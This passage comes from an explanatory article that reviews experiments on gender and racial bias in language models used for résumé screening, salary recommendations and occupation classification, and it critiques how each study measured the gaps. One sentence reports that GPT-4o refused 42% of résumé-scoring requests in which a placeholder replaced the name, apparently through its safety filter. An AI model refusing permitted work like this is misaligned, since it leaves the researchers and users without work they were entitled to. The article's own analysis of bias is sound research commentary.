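|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.55% | −9 | 8 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o alone | 85.11% | −5 | 7 |
| Rewritten by GenWriter | 89.15% | −1 | 3 |

When trained on the original text, BERT tended to mistake male nurses for surgeons and female surgeons for nurses. GenWriter reduced the gender gaps by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons, while GPT-4o alone reduced them by 44% and 12%.

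These percentages make small differences look precise. The 12% is a fall from eight points to seven, or about six of the 627 female surgeons in the test. GenWriter's improvement for nurses is larger, at about 40 of the 502 male nurses. But Soundararajan and Delany report only one result for each training set, and a classifier trained on 300 biographies could easily give somewhat different results if trained on another 300.

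A classifier can have a small gap just because it is inaccurate. One that guessed at random would recognise half of the male surgeons and half of the female ones, and so have no gap. Accuracy fell by more than four points with GPT-4o's rewriting, which could explain some of the improvement. GenWriter kept nearly all the accuracy, so this explanation is much less plausible for its results.

Half of the training biographies in each occupation were about women, so "she" could not help BERT tell nurses from surgeons in that data. The original gaps must have come from other differences between the biographies or from associations that BERT had already learned. The experiment shows that rewording can reduce a gap even if every name and pronoun stays. But it tested a way to train a fairer classifier, and did not measure how the same rewording would change the gaps found in someone else's finished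 model.

### Salaries with and without biographies

Nghiem and colleagues edited only the text that the tested models read. They asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 to recommend salaries in two settings. In one, the prompt gave an occupation and a first name and stated that the candidate met the minimum qualifications. In the other, the prompt gave the occupation and a neutral biography with the name inserted.

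They expected the extra information to reduce the differences between names. Whether it did depends on which of their averages is used. The table shows the average size of the salary gap between men's and women's names, ignoring its direction.

| Model | Occupations in the average | Name only | Name and neutral biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Those with a significant gap | 3.75% | 1.17% |
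| Llama 3 | 16 with official pay data for men and women | 0.42% | 1.01% |
| GPT-3.5 | Those with a significant gap | 1.13% | 0.73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 with official pay data for men and women | 0.14% | 0.40% |

By the first measure, Llama 3's gap fell by more than two thirds. By the second, it more than doubled.

Part of the explanation is that the test with biographies used 20 times as many prompts. With names alone, each model gave two answers for each of the 320 names in each occupation. Adding biographies put every name in 20 different texts per occupation, which brought the total to 716,800 prompts for the two models together. A larger test can detect smaller gaps, and including these lowers the average significant gap. The gap was significant in 12 of the 28 occupations for Llama 3 and in four for GPT-3.5 when the models saw only names. With biographies, 26 occupations had a significant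 gap for at least one model. The analysis probably counts some of these gaps as significant too readily, because it does not account for differences between individual names.

An invented example shows how the two averages can move in opposite directions. Suppose that with names alone, one occupation out of ten has a gap of 4% and the other nine have gaps of 0.2%, too small to be statistically significant. With biographies, the large gap falls to 3%, the small ones rise to 1% each, and all ten are significant. The average significant gap falls from 4% to 1.2%, while the average over all ten occupations rises from 0.58% to 1.2%.

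The two averages also cover different occupations, and this probably matters more. Llama 3's 12 significant gaps with names alone averaged 3.75%, so they add up to 45 percentage points. The gaps for all 16 occupations with pay data average 0.42% and add up to less than seven points, so at least 38 of the 45 points must come from occupations outside the 16. The 16 exclude surgeons and physicians, whose earnings were above the limit of the official figures, and several artistic occupations. When Nghiem and colleagues divided the names by both race and gender, Llama 3's most notable gaps with names alone were for surgeons, comedians, composers, physicians and poets, none of which are among the 16.

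In some of these occupations, the differences were much smaller with biographies than with names alone. With names alone, Llama 3 offered surgeons with white men's names 13.29% more than the average for surgeons, and those with Black women's names 10.24% less, so the offers to Black women's names were about 21% lower than those to white men's. With biographies, the difference was 4.8%, or roughly $19,000 on a salary of $404,350. Surgeons had the largest gaps in the first test, so some of this fall may be a return to a more typical value. But the choice of occupations can't explain the fall, because both figures are for surgeons.

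The reason the gaps grew in more ordinary occupations is less clear. Perhaps a model given only a name and "accountant" outputs nearly the same standard salary for everybody, whereas adding a biography makes a range of salaries plausible, and the name can then affect which one it outputs. The change in the prompt's wording could also have contributed.

Adding biographies to the names reversed some gaps. With names alone, GPT-3.5 made higher offers to women's names than to men's for attorneys and physicians. With biographies, white women's names received 1.1% less than white men's for attorneys and 1.9% less for physicians. Racial gaps changed too. With names alone, both models gave their highest offers to white men's names in nearly all the occupations where the groups differed significantly. With biographies, each model offered Black men's names significantly more than white men's in 16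 of the 28 occupations, and significantly less in only one or two.

### What the salary experiment leaves out

Nghiem and colleagues compared a prompt without a biography to a prompt with a neutral one, which measures the effect of adding a biography, not the effect of rewriting it. They didn't run the original biographies, with their own names and pronouns, which they needed to measure how neutralising changed the gap. They also had no condition in which GPT-4o rewrote the biographies but kept the gendered words. The 1.17% gap could be larger or smaller than the one Llama 3 would produce with ordinary biographies.

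Their data could also show whether salaries differ between women's and men's biographies, and whether the effect of a name depends on whose biography it is in. The researchers report neither result. Adding two terms to the earlier model for salaries would give both:

salary = α + βF + γW + δFW + u(name) + v(biography) + ε,

where F is still 1 for a woman's name, and W is 1 for a biography that originally described a woman. The gap between women's and men's names is β in men's biographies and β + δ in women's. The gap between women's and men's biographies under men's names is γ. It combines real differences in careers, any reaction to leftover clues, and any errors GPT-4o made more often for one gender.

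The data would give a much better estimate of δ than of γ. Suppose salaries typically differ by $15,000 between biographies within an occupation. With ten women's and ten men's biographies, the difference in average salary would have a standard error of about $6,700. Averaging across all 28 occupations would still leave a standard error of about $1,300. Comparisons between names avoid most of this variation because every name appears in every biography. The design can therefore detect an effect of about 1% from a name, but could easily miss a difference several times larger between men's and women's biographies in a single occupation.

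### Real applications with new names

Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the 801 Texas teaching applications from 1 to 5, first as submitted and then without names, pronouns and other obvious demographic indicators. They also gave each application eight new identities, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. Titles and pronouns matched the new names, which avoids pairing a gendered name such as "Brett" with the neutral pronoun "their".

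With the original applications, the disparity depended on the score needed to pass. If passing required a 5, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often, and men and women passed at nearly equal rates. If a 3 was enough, all groups passed at similar rates. All these estimates were imprecise.

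The new identities gave a more consistent result. The models rated applicants with women's names moderately higher than those with men's, and generally rated Asian, Black and Hispanic applicants higher than white ones. The pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or replaced the district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), suggests that training meant to correct bias may have caused these preferences, but does not test this.

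The effects were small in practical terms. Across the eleven models in the paper's *Supplemental Material*, hiring rates differed by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest pass marks. Allowing for the effect of each name hardly changed the estimates, so the differences were not due to a few odd names.

Removing the names and pronouns changed the impact ratios relatively little. This is consistent with the cues having a small effect, but it isn't strong evidence that names made no difference. About two thirds of the applicants were women. If a quarter of applicants received a 5, the difference between women's and men's pass rates would have a standard error of about three percentage points, as large as the effect of the names. The model could also have inferred gender and race from the remaining text. In the *Supplemental Material*, a classifier predicted both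 almost as well from the redacted applications as from the unredacted ones.

Nearly all eleven models had an impact ratio at one or more pass marks that could raise concerns under the American "four-fifths" rule, which flags cases where one group's selection rate is 80% or less of another's. An auditor who saw only such a ratio might recommend removing names, but in these applications that would probably have changed the ratio very little.

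### When the name was an advantage

If a model favours women's names, removing the names takes away an advantage for women. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found such an advantage in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They put 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format, combined each with 12 men's and 12 women's names, and had five models score the candidates from 1 to 10 in Japanese. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average, which is about the same as giving one woman in six an extra point.

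The researchers then tried two remedies. An instruction to disregard names and gender had no detectable effect. In an analysis of the four models other than GPT-4o, replacing each name with a placeholder reduced women's advantage by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to almost zero.

The second result follows from the experiment's design, so it is not strong evidence for removing names. The male and female versions of a résumé differed only in the name. Removing it made the two prompts identical, as Hoffstedde and colleagues acknowledge, so any remaining difference could only be random variation. The experiment could not show whether a disparity would remain between real men's and women's résumés.

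The program that removed the names found every one, and the placeholder had no noticeable effect on scores apart from its effect on the gender gap. If the analysis was set up in the usual way, this would mean that candidates without a name scored about the same as men, and so the models had been raising scores for women's names rather than lowering them for men's.

GPT-4o reacted differently to the placeholder, refusing 42% of the requests that contained it, so the analysis excludes that model. The researchers attribute the refusals to its safety filter, because the placeholder labelled the missing name as a private person's. A placeholder that doesn't mention privacy, such as "the candidate", might avoid the problem. Tests of neutral text should record refusals as well as scores, because a model may refuse some kinds of application more often than others.

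Removing names can also widen a disparity in real hiring. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a programme in which the French public employment service sent résumés to volunteer firms. The firms were randomly assigned to receive résumés with or without names. Those that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

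Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations. The firms that volunteered may have been unusual, for example because they already treated minority candidates well. Employers may also give less weight to a bad sign in a résumé, such as a long period out of work, if they know that the candidate belongs to a minority and think discrimination is a likely reason for it. They can't do this when the name is removed.

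Suppose that half of minority applicants and a fifth of majority applicants have been out of work for a long time (these figures are invented):

| | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Interview rate without a period out of work | 20% | 20% |
| Interview rate with one, names shown | 4% | 12% |
| Interview rate with one, names hidden | 5% | 5% |
| Overall interview rate, names shown | 16.8% | 16% |
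| Overall interview rate, names hidden | 17% | 12.5% |

When names are shown, the employer favours the minority applicant over another with an identical résumé. Hiding the names ends this unequal treatment but increases the overall gap from 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points. A correspondence experiment would classify the employer as biased with names shown and unbiased with names hidden, while an audit based on selection rates would reach the opposite conclusion.

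People made the French firms' decisions, so we can't infer from them whether language models make similar allowances. A researcher could test this by inserting the same names into biographies with and without a long period out of work. If the effect of the name differs between the two, an average over all the biographies will hide the difference, and removing the names will affect some applicants much more than others.
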